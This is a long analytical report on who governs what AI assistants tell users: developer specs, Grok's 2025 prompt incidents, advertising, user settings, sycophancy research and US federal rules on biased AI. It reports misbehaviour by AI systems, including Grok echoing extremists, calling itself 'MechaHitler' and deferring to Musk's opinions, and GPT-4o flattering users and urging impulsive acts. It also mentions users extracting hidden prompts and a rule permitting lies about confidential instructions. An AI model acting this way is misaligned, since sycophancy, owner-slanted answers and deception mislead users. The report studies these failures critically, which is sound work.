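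Anthropic wants Claude to be "unbiased and even-handed" on political topics. In Claude's constitution, it asks for the reticence of a judge or civil servant and allows Claude to acknowledge that it has a view while declining to share it. In 2025, OpenAI gave "I don't have any opinions on that" as an example of a good answer to a question about affirmative action. Anthropic's approach is more honest for a model that has a lean, as Muse Glimmer did in the tests by Pradhan and colleagues. xAI told Grok to search for sources representing all sides, assume that viewpoints in the media are biased, and not avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate.

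Developers' published rules differ on what an assistant should do when a user rejects a settled fact. OpenAI's first Model Spec included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In its example, the assistant told someone who insisted the Earth was flat that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. By 2025 OpenAI wanted the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrased the question, but it still didn't want the assistant to "try to persuade the user". Anthropic asks Claude to state clear evidence plainly even when it is unwelcome. xAI's prompt of May 2025 told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority. That gives Grok little help in recognising when a question is settled.

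**Comforting falsehoods.** OpenAI and Anthropic both rule out white lies. If someone who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will forgive them, OpenAI's assistant must not reply that it is sure she will. OpenAI also counts it as a lie to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, so the reassuring reply about rent control would break the rule even though it contains no false sentence. Mowshowitz observes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that many good people tell white lies more freely than this. Anthropic says honesty is "even more crucial" in Claude's case because of its influence on society. In its prompts, xAI asked for truth-seeking in general but included no specific rule about comforting falsehoods.

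The two companies differ on who can suspend the rule. OpenAI's 2025 text let a business customer suspend it with an explicit instruction. Its example is a company that names its bot Fred and doesn't want users to know that the bot runs on GPT-4. If a user asks, the approved answer is "I'm not sure". Anthropic lets a business give Claude another name and have it decline to discuss the underlying model, but Claude may not directly deny being Claude.

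**Changing the user's mind.** OpenAI forbids the assistant to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and counts selective emphasis as steering. The words "of its own" mean the assistant may still pursue someone else's agenda. OpenAI allows a business customer to have the model answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and concedes that the user "may not be aware" of this. A landlords' association could set up a housing adviser in the same way, though OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibit some forms of deliberate deception. OpenAI sets a stricter standard for ChatGPT, where outside customisation must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

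Anthropic's constitution permits influence through evidence, sound argument and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign of manipulation. In July 2025 xAI told Grok to do its own research and reach its own conclusions before answering requests for partisan arguments. That instruction gives the model's opinion more weight than either rival's rules do.

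### What publication makes possible

Published rules help people tell a mistake from a policy. When GPT-4o began flattering its users, OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy, as *SpecEval* (2025) points out, so anyone could see that the model was breaking them. Conversely, a user who discovered the hidden opponent of affirmative action might assume the model had malfunctioned, but the Model Spec shows that OpenAI permits this behavior.

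Publication also reveals rules that few people would guess. In the 2025 text, OpenAI ruled that an assistant probed for confidential instructions should refuse rather than lie, but that even an outright lie was better than disclosing them. The company limited this rule to instructions explicitly marked confidential and expected such cases to be extremely rare. Still, a user who asks an assistant about its hidden instructions can't fully rely on the answer, and we know this only because OpenAI published the rule.

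It is easier to hold a company to a promise it has published. Customers and journalists can quote the text, and in the United States a company that breaks its promises to consumers may be guilty of a deceptive practice. But OpenAI said in 2025 that its models did "not yet fully reflect" its rules and that the public version of the rules might leave out some details. Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude may fall short of the constitution, and promise that Anthropic will be open about the gaps. These honest warnings also make it harder to show that either company has broken its word.

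A specification describes what a developer wants, while a system prompt is part of what the model receives. Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since 2024. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI committed to further transparency when system messages significantly change ChatGPT's behaviour, which is a weaker commitment than publishing the messages. Grok provides the strongest evidence of what published prompts can and can't show.

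### Grok in 2025

In February 2025 users got Grok to display its instructions. One was to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who controls xAI, or President Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said an employee had added that instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

On May 14 Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. xAI reported that someone had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised a review process to stop employees from changing them alone.

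In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The published prompts gave outsiders a plausible cause but not the full explanation. They showed that xAI had recently added the line about "politically incorrect" claims and later deleted it. When the company apologised on July 12, however, it blamed different instructions. It said a software update, active for 16 hours, had brought back old lines. One of these told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which xAI said had led it to echo extremist users.

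Days after the MechaHitler posts, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The programmer Simon Willison found no instruction to do so in its system prompt. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. The original prompt was accurate, but readers could not have learned about the slant from it, because the slant came from the model's reasoning.

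Some changes were open and deliberate. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that after Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk publicly objected and promised to "fix" the answer in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates. The publicity didn't stop Musk from making the change, which is among the clearest cases of one executive making an influence choice for millions of people.

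### When advertisers pay

A developer that sells advertising has a second reason to influence its users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that combining ads with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and called ads a last resort. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. It promised that ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers, and not show them near sensitive topics such as health and politics. The test began in February with American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan.

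Anthropic took the opposite position that month. It said that Claude would remain free of ads, that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers, and that those answers would not include product placements users hadn't asked for. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can look for the cause, but ads would give it a reason to also consider whether there is something to sell. The policy could change, and Anthropic said it would explain its reasons if it did.

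Altman replied that Anthropic's television commercials were dishonest. They mocked assistants that slip ads into their advice, and he said OpenAI would never run ads that way. He also argued that ads pay for access for people who can't afford a subscription. That is a real benefit, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in advertising that its assistant has no ads. Musk went further, telling advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions.

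OpenAI's separation of ads from answers addresses the crudest problem, which is a sponsor buying a sentence in an answer. It does less about the incentive that advertising creates. A company that earns more when people stay longer and discuss their purchases might gradually train its model to encourage both, even if no advertiser asks. But OpenAI says it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent, and its 2025 Model Spec barred the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself.

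Outsiders can partly test the promise, since subscribers to the more expensive plans see no ads. Researchers could ask both kinds of account the same shopping questions and compare the answers. If the free plan's answers consistently favoured sponsors more, that would be strong evidence that the developer had broken its promise. Matching answers would be weaker evidence that it had kept the promise, because both plans could share the same slant.

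### Persuasion as a safety risk

Large developers also publish risk frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each category, and would not release one that remained above medium after safeguards. In August 2024, it rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's text as medium, just above the threshold for that rating.

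OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025. The revised framework covers risks of severe harm that are, among other things, measurable and either instantaneous or irreversible. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, investigations of misuse, and a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying.

This reasoning has some merit. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders in 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had mostly faded after about ten months, which doesn't look like an instantaneous catastrophe. But a slow shift in opinion across hundreds of millions of users wouldn't count as an instantaneous catastrophe either, however large it became. The change also had a practical effect, because a high persuasion score could block a release under the old framework and nothing in the Model Spec can.

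Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. It set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes the concern as AI's ability to alter thought and behaviour "in negative and deceptive ways", and presents the DeepMind research on manipulation discussed in the previous section.

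DeepMind and OpenAI reached different conclusions about whether to include much the same risk in their safety frameworks. Both focus on what other people might do with a powerful model. A developer that gave its own assistant a mild political slant would probably not trigger DeepMind's threshold, and OpenAI no longer measures persuasion under its framework.

### How far a published rule binds its author

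Published rules can be too vague to settle the cases people care about. In 2025, OpenAI told its assistant to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". On rent control, most economists in the Clark Center's poll doubted that a cap would help, while New York's voters elected a mayor who promised a freeze. An assistant could emphasise either side and claim to have followed the rule, depending on whose acceptance it counts. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 revision have obvious answers, and so don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

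Anthropic replies that some vagueness is worth having. Askell and Carlsmith argue that rules often fail to anticipate situations and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. They acknowledge that relying on judgment comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". This is a reasonable way to design an assistant that must handle almost any question, but it gives outsiders a poor way to check the assistant, since almost any answer might be someone's idea of good judgment.

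Askell and Carlsmith's own reasoning suggests a compromise, since they favour firm rules where a lack of commitments would create incentives for manipulation. Paid recommendations and answers about the developer's owner or political allies are good examples. A rule that no one may pay to alter an answer is much easier to check than a general aim of being fair.

Developers can also rewrite their rules whenever they like, without approval from any outside body. OpenAI has published at least six versions of its Model Spec in two and a half years. *SpecEval* records versions from May 2024, February 2025 and April 2025. Others followed in October 2025, in December 2025 with OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), and in October 2026. Askell and Carlsmith expect Anthropic's constitution to change "in important ways" too.

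The companies answer that fixing the rules now would lock in their mistakes, and that is hard to dispute given how bad the flat-Earth example looks after two years. People can also see what has changed, because OpenAI keeps dated versions online. Mowshowitz compared the last two and found that the most basic commitments, which OpenAI calls red lines, were the same, but that OpenAI had removed the sections asking the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI had described its cuts as retiring style guidance, and Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. He could see the change and dispute OpenAI's description of it because the rules were published, but he had no say in whether it happened.

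The rules also have gaps in coverage. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models but not fully to some specialised ones. In 2025, OpenAI promised to be open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour in its own consumer products. It encourages business customers to do the same, "though we do not require it". A similar gap at xAI came to light in August 2025, when its website accidentally exposed instructions for Grok characters, including a "crazy conspiracist" meant to hold wild theories about everything.

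Nobody outside these companies has a general power to enforce the rules. The developers point out that they invite feedback, sometimes consult the public, publish test results and stand to lose users if they break their word. Those pressures worked when people publicly mocked GPT-4o's flattery. They are much weaker against a slant that no single user would notice, and outsiders have to test for themselves whether a model's behaviour matches its published rules.

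## When the user decides through settings and choice of assistant

A developer's published rules apply to everyone, including people who disagree with them. The alternative is to let users decide how an assistant should influence them, by changing its settings or switching to another assistant.

### The case for user choice

Whether rent control is a good policy depends on the goal, and the tenant knows her own goals better than OpenAI does. She also has to live with the result. A company that picks the goal for her makes a decision that should be hers, even if it picks well.

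People also disagree about values in ways that more research won't resolve. In April 2025, after withdrawing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI said that a single default could not suit all of its 500 million users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

Others favour user choice because they distrust any single arbiter. Developers, governments and expert panels can all be mistaken or partisan, and if one of them sets the answer for everyone, its mistakes reach everyone. When people use assistants with different leanings, some errors cancel out, and those who knowingly choose a partisan assistant can discount what it says.

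### What each control hands over

| Design | Available now? | What the user decides | What stays with the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Custom instructions | Yes | Goals, background and preferred style | Which instructions outrank the user's |
| Personality and tone | Yes | Warmth, formatting, emoji | What else changes along with the tone |
| Memory controls | Yes | Which facts the assistant keeps | What it infers from them |
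| Choice of model | Yes | Which developer's package of choices to accept | Everything in the package, and how long it is on offer |
| Selectable viewpoint | Mostly by written request | The political or moral perspective | How the model interprets that perspective |
| Middleware | On some social networks | Who filters or labels the material | What the filter is able to see |
| Duty of loyalty | A proposal | Whom the assistant works for | How it judges the user's interests |

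Custom instructions are the most useful of these for questions of value. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* says they apply to new conversations until the user changes or removes them. The tenant could write "judge housing policies by what they do for current residents" and so choose the goal on which the verdict depends. But *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains that her instructions rank below those of the developer and of any business running the assistant. If a housing website has told its assistant to take the landlords' side, that instruction, which she won't see, may override hers.

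ChatGPT users can choose a base style such as Professional, Candid or Cynical (TechRadar, *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*). Since December 2025, they can also ask for more or less warmth and enthusiasm (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*). These settings are meant to change the tone of an answer without changing its evidence.

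Memory controls let users review, change or remove what the assistant has remembered. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Users can't choose what the model infers from these sources. OpenAI warns on a separate help page that a saved memory may override the personality a user has selected, so a new setting may not take full effect if it conflicts with something the user said months ago.

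Users can choose a model only for as long as the company offers it. After GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, many people who used ChatGPT for emotional support still preferred GPT-4o, and TechRadar's *This underrated ChatGPT feature lets you replace AI's annoying personality* noted that nobody knew how long they could keep it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users can always switch to a rival's assistant, but they have to accept that company's choices as a package too.

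OpenAI's 2026 rules let users write a political viewpoint into their ChatGPT instructions, though the settings include no menu of viewpoints. Users can also pick an assistant known for a particular viewpoint, such as Grok.

In 2020, a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed middleware as a remedy for the power of social media companies. Each user would choose an independent firm to rank, label or filter what the platform shows them. The social network Bluesky already lets people choose feeds and content labels that others have made.

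Middleware is harder to apply to an assistant than to a social network, where a filter can reorder posts that already exist. An assistant writes one reply, and a filter that sees only that reply can flag a false claim but can't easily tell what is missing. To find out, it would have to search for evidence itself, which would more or less make it a second assistant. The filter would also need to read every conversation, and somebody would have to pay for it. The legal scholar Daphne Keller raised both privacy and money as problems for the original proposal.

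A duty of loyalty, by contrast, gives the user no setting to adjust. Legal scholars including Jack Balkin, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued that companies entrusted with people's data should owe them duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. For an assistant, this would rule out the landlords' secret payment and protect people who never open a settings menu. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that such a duty clashes with what a company owes its shareholders, especially if the company depends on advertising. A loyal assistant would also sometimes have to disappoint a user who wants to hear something untrue, just as a loyal lawyer tells a client that the case is weak.

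### Most people keep the default

Neumann and colleagues cite research showing that most users never change a system's defaults. If 100 million of a billion users changed a setting, the company's choice would still govern the answers the other 900 million get.

A chatbot's default behavior is not necessarily neutral. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. A chatbot with no special instructions behaved just like one told to supply examples that confirmed the user's guess. Among people given random examples that fit the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among those using the default chatbot.

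Neumann and colleagues also asked users what they know and want. They collected 1,309 system prompts, sorted the contents into seven topics, and surveyed 109 people using real examples. Of those surveyed, 43% knew that such instructions existed, 45% had suspected something of the kind, and only 12% had been unaware. The risk that most worried participants was biased worldviews.

Of the participants, 89% wanted to see system prompts at least some of the time, including 21% who said it depended on the situation. Most of them accepted that publishing the prompts carries security risks but still wanted it. While 79% wanted some influence over the prompts, only 8% wanted to edit them freely. One participant said, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI". The most popular options were setting preferences (20%) and choosing from ready-made versions (15%).

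The sample was small and English-speaking, and almost four-fifths of participants used AI several times a week or more, so the general public probably knows less. People also tend to ask for more control than they use. The survey supports readable prompts and a few well-designed options more strongly than a blank box for users to fill in.

### Do people choose flattery?

User choice would be a poor safeguard if people reliably chose assistants that told them they were right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found some reason to worry. They tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

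They then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a franker AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI felt 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and trusted the AI more. In an earlier version of the study, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the sycophantic AI's replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to use it again.

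*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) added an unmodified model to the comparison. In the study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The unmodified version had no special instructions, and the others were told to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On a separate test in which a user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the unmodified version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, but they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly above the unmodified one.

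The best evidence against the worry is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Its 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments, charity and public policy. Each person said which way they were leaning, and then either chatted with an AI or didn't. The ordinary AI gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to drive them apart. A version told to be more sycophantic had a weaker effect, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable.

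These results conflict less than they first appear to. People seem to like about as much flattery as they already get. They rate a much franker assistant lower, but rate a more flattering one little or no higher. On harm, Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a frank one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no adviser. A flattering adviser can be worse than a frank one but better than none. The user's self-image also matters, and few investment decisions involve it, while quarrels with friends nearly always do. If this reading is right, free choice won't push the market towards ever more flattery, but it won't reward the frankest assistant either.

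OpenAI's update to GPT-4o showed how misleading user approval can be. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in small trials liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update on April 24.

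The new model flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let behaviour problems block future releases, even when user trials look good.

This was a failure of user choice only in a loose sense, because nobody had chosen a flattering assistant. People had clicked on individual replies they liked, and OpenAI had used those clicks to shape one default for everyone. Someone can enjoy a compliment without wanting an adviser who always flatters them.

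What users appear to want also depends on how you ask them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large sets of human ratings. Overall, raters favoured the more agreeable of two replies by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. But when a user made a mistaken moral claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Annotators in another project, which recruited from five countries to study diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable reply.

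### Memory, and assistants that share one's politics

When an assistant has memory, a user's passing remark can act as a setting. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 US students, then asked five models for personal advice with and without a memory profile of each student. The profile increased overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.1, so developers may be able to add memory without increasing sycophancy.

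Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly found, across 14 models, that putting a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Adding conversations with a different person also raised it, while long impersonal text slightly lowered it. Models seem to defer more when the context is personal, whether or not it includes this user's beliefs.

A model can also guess a user's politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory to give it user opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it about unrelated topics. ChatGPT's answers followed the politics it had inferred. Without such information, they were closest to the answers it gave left-leaning users. Someone who mentions one conservative opinion has not asked for conservative answers on everything else, so OpenAI's later rule against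 adopting a viewpoint based on a guess is sensible, provided its models follow it.

Other users deliberately choose a partisan assistant. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot for checking political headlines. In their second experiment, 293 Americans chose between the two after seeing examples of the news outlets each would use. Among liberals, 89% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75% of moderates, while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

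The choice did less damage than one might expect. Both bots judged most headlines correctly, though the right-leaning one did worse. It recognised 80% to 86% of true headlines as true, compared with 88% to 91% for the other bot. When a bot was right, people generally moved towards the truth even if its politics differed from theirs. But they also followed it when it was wrong, so users who can pick their fact-checker evidently can't be counted on to catch its mistakes. In the experiment where people chose their bot, their trust in a true headline rose by 1.09 points on a five-point scale when the bot confirmed it, and fell by 1.02 when the bot wrongly called it false.

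He and colleagues told both bots, whatever their political leaning, to cite established fact-checking services where possible. Users hadn't chosen this rule, and it accounted for part of the bots' accuracy.

### Tone and values, but not facts

That design resembles the usual compromise, which lets users control the tone of an answer and the values behind it, but not the facts. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, likewise separates sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about values. OpenAI similarly requires that the facts stay the same however a user phrases a question.

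There is some evidence that tone and substance can be separated. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether a reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. How right people felt depended on whether the reply took their side, and its tone made no significant difference.

However, the researchers had controlled the content of those replies, and a model that has to write warmly may change the content too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work showing that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. The sample answers in OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* also differ in substance. The warmer answer to a request for job interview tips opens with "You've got this", which the model can't know, and omits the cooler answer's advice to research the company. These are brief illustrations, not test results, but a company that offers a warmth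 setting should check its effect on accuracy before telling users that it changes only the style.

A man with prostate cancer that hasn't spread may have to choose between surgery and regular monitoring. In ProtecT, a large British trial, about 3% of men had died of the disease after 15 years, whichever treatment they were assigned. The cancer had spread in 9.4% of the monitoring group and 4.7% of the surgery group, but surgery led to more incontinence and sexual problems. Only he can say whether the risk of spread or the side effects matter more to him. If he dreads incontinence more than a later spread of the cancer, an assistant can fairly lean towards monitoring, and can be as gentle or as blunt as he likes.

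Suppose he then tells the assistant that he can't bear bad news. Leaving out the 9.4% would respect his wishes, and doctors sometimes let patients decline information. But if he comes away thinking that monitoring carries no extra risk, his preference about tone has led to a false belief about his illness. The assistant can respect that preference without misleading him about the facts if it tells him that there is a risk it hasn't described, that the risk bears on his decision, and that he can ask about it at any time.

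It holds less well in politics. Suppose two voters, one who has chosen a left-leaning assistant and one who has chosen a right-leaning one, ask whether their state should require identification at polling stations. The economists Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons studied US elections from 2008 to 2018 and found that strict identification laws did not reduce turnout, overall or among minority voters, and had no effect on fraud. The left-leaning assistant could mention only the finding on fraud, and the right-leaning one only the finding on turnout. Both answers would be accurate, but each voter would become more confident without learning of the study's other finding.

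A stricter rule would let the user's chosen viewpoint determine how an answer weighs the findings, but not which findings it includes. Someone would then have to decide which findings are important enough for every user to hear, and in today's assistants that is still mostly the developer.

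## When the government sets the standard of truth

A government could instead decide what an AI tells its users is true. Governments already control some of what companies tell the public. The US Food and Drug Administration decides what a drug maker may claim on a label, and few patients would rather the drug maker decided. An AI assistant is much harder to regulate this way because it answers questions about almost everything, including the government itself.

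### The case for public authority

Nobody elected the people who write OpenAI's Model Spec or Grok's system prompt. When Musk disliked one of Grok's answers, he could get it changed overnight, and users could only complain or leave. Officials in a democracy answer to voters, at least indirectly, and people can challenge their decisions in court.

Governments can also find out things that users can't. Camargo proved that answers alone don't reveal which layer of a system produced a slant, but an agency with the power to demand documents could read the system prompt and the sponsor's contract.

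Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act already bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and a company that advertises impartial answers while secretly selling slanted ones seems an obvious target for enforcement. Governments are also customers. A housing office that buys a chatbot to explain who qualifies for help with rent can reasonably insist that the chatbot not campaign for or against rent control.

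Supporters of federal standards can cite Google's Gemini as a good example of what can go wrong without them. In February 2024 it drew America's Founding Fathers and German soldiers of the Second World War as people of various races. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where a range was plainly wrong. Google hadn't told users about this tuning, which produced false pictures of history.

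### What Washington requires of the AI it buys

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gives agencies instructions for applying them. Officials usually cite it by its number, M-26-04. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management.

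Under the first principle, "truth-seeking", models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". OpenAI and Anthropic would object to little of this, since both already ask much the same of their models.

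The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan and bars them from slanting their answers to suit "ideological dogmas". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

That last sentence is much more permissive than the order's title suggests. The word "intentionally" exempts a lean that a model picked up from its training text, although the user gets the same slanted answer either way. A vendor may also build in a political judgment deliberately, provided that users ask for it or can easily see it. *Comments of Public Knowledge* (2026), by the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, points out that the order lets vendors meet this requirement by disclosing their system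 prompts. The neutrality principle is therefore largely a disclosure rule, and a model instructed to favour rent control could presumably qualify if the instructions were in plain view.

Vought doesn't define "ideological dogmas" or set a score that models must reach on a bias test. Trump's order does name ideas the administration objects to: "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Conservatives mostly use these terms to criticise the left. A vendor would learn from the list which opinions to remove, but little about what a neutral answer on taxes or immigration looks like.

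For every purchase, the agency has to request four things from the vendor:

- the policy on acceptable use
- a card summarising the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for system prompts, details of content filters, results of political bias tests and a list of any training done outside the United States. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of other governments, including US states such as Colorado and foreign governments such as China's. Vought advises agencies not to demand model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

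Agencies must make compliance a condition of payment, so they can cancel the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages the agencies that run them to follow the principles where feasible. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the vendor, which is the weak point. Tests by Pradhan and colleagues showed that a model can look neutral until someone forces it to choose a side, so a vendor that never forces the choice can truthfully report that its model looks neutral.

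### From the memo to a contract

The Department of Energy applied the memo in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 instruction to its purchasing officials. The instruction includes a ready-made contract clause that is stricter than what Vought asked for.

The Department of Energy's contract clause requires contractors to ensure that an AI system does not, by default, "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whether or not anyone intended the bias. The clause makes an exception when users explicitly request a particular perspective, but not when the vendor has disclosed the bias. A vendor that was completely open about its model's political bias could therefore satisfy OMB's memo and still breach its contract with the department.

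Protecting every "viewpoint" can also conflict with truth-seeking. Suppose someone asks a department chatbot whether nuclear power is unusually dangerous. Per unit of electricity, nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal. The answer would be less truthful without this fact, but including it disadvantages the view that nuclear power is unusually dangerous. The clause imposes both duties without ranking them. A sensible official would want the fact included, but the contractor has to guess which duty comes first.

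The department has given itself enforcement powers. Vendors must test for bias, using "prompt pairs" where feasible, and recheck compliance every year. A prompt pair puts matching questions from opposite political sides. Vendors must also provide information about system prompts on request. If the department finds systematic bias, the vendor must fix it at its own expense. A vendor that misses the deadline can lose payment, have functions suspended or lose the contract. The officials who approve the test questions will therefore decide much of what neutrality means in practice.

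The clause applies only where AI is a predominant part of what the department is buying. For now, it excludes the management contracts under which companies and universities run nearly all of the department's national laboratories.

Federal purchasing rules could also affect the assistants everyone else uses. In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, a free-market think tank, Purnell and Thierer (2026) argue that companies generally can't build a separate version of a chatbot for each state, so the strictest big state can set the national standard. The same could happen with a customer as large as the federal government. But a vendor may be able to satisfy an agency by changing only the system prompt, at very little cost, so the effect on other users could be small.

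### The FTC's theory of hidden steering

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5, proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that would apply to any company marketing AI, not just those selling to the government. In a second executive order, 14365, in December 2025, Trump had asked the FTC for a policy statement explaining when federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs".

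The FTC reasons that AI companies have for years advertised, outright or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer they can, so customers expect answers that aim to be accurate and to serve their purpose. On this reasoning, a company that secretly steers its answers towards another objective misleads those customers, and Section 5 forbids misleading reasonable customers about things that matter to their decisions.

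The law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), quotes the FTC's example of a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". Ordinary hallucinations, where a model makes something up because of the technology's limits, don't count as deception, but misrepresenting how often they happen might.

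Although the FTC worries mostly about ideology, its reasoning also applies to commercial interests. Suppose a housing website's assistant poses as a neutral adviser while following hidden instructions to argue the landlords' case. The assistant is serving an objective that the tenant didn't ask for and wouldn't expect. The theory works better here than in most political cases, because people can see that the website misled the tenant without deciding whether rent control is a good idea.

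A company could avoid liability by clearly disclosing that it puts some other objective ahead of the ones users asked for or would expect. A line in the terms of service, or a single notice that later marketing obscures, may not be enough. The further the steering departs from what people expect, the more "persistent and prominent" the disclosure has to be. The FTC offers no model wording. Arnold & Porter ask, for example, whether a company could just announce that its outputs are designed to comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law.

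The proposal has no legal force yet. The FTC (2026) announced that its commissioners had voted two to none to publish it, and took comments until July 31. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), an entry in an online tracker, then listed the FTC as processing the responses. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still classed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have finalised it since. Even a final version would only announce how the FTC reads Section 5, and the FTC would still have to win a case to punish a company.

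### Is steering the same as editing?

Groups that often disagree with one another about regulation objected to the proposal. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation raise a technical objection, arguing that the FTC imagines an unaltered, accurate model that developers then distort, when no such model exists. Post-training makes a model useful, and it consists largely of people's choices about which answers are better.

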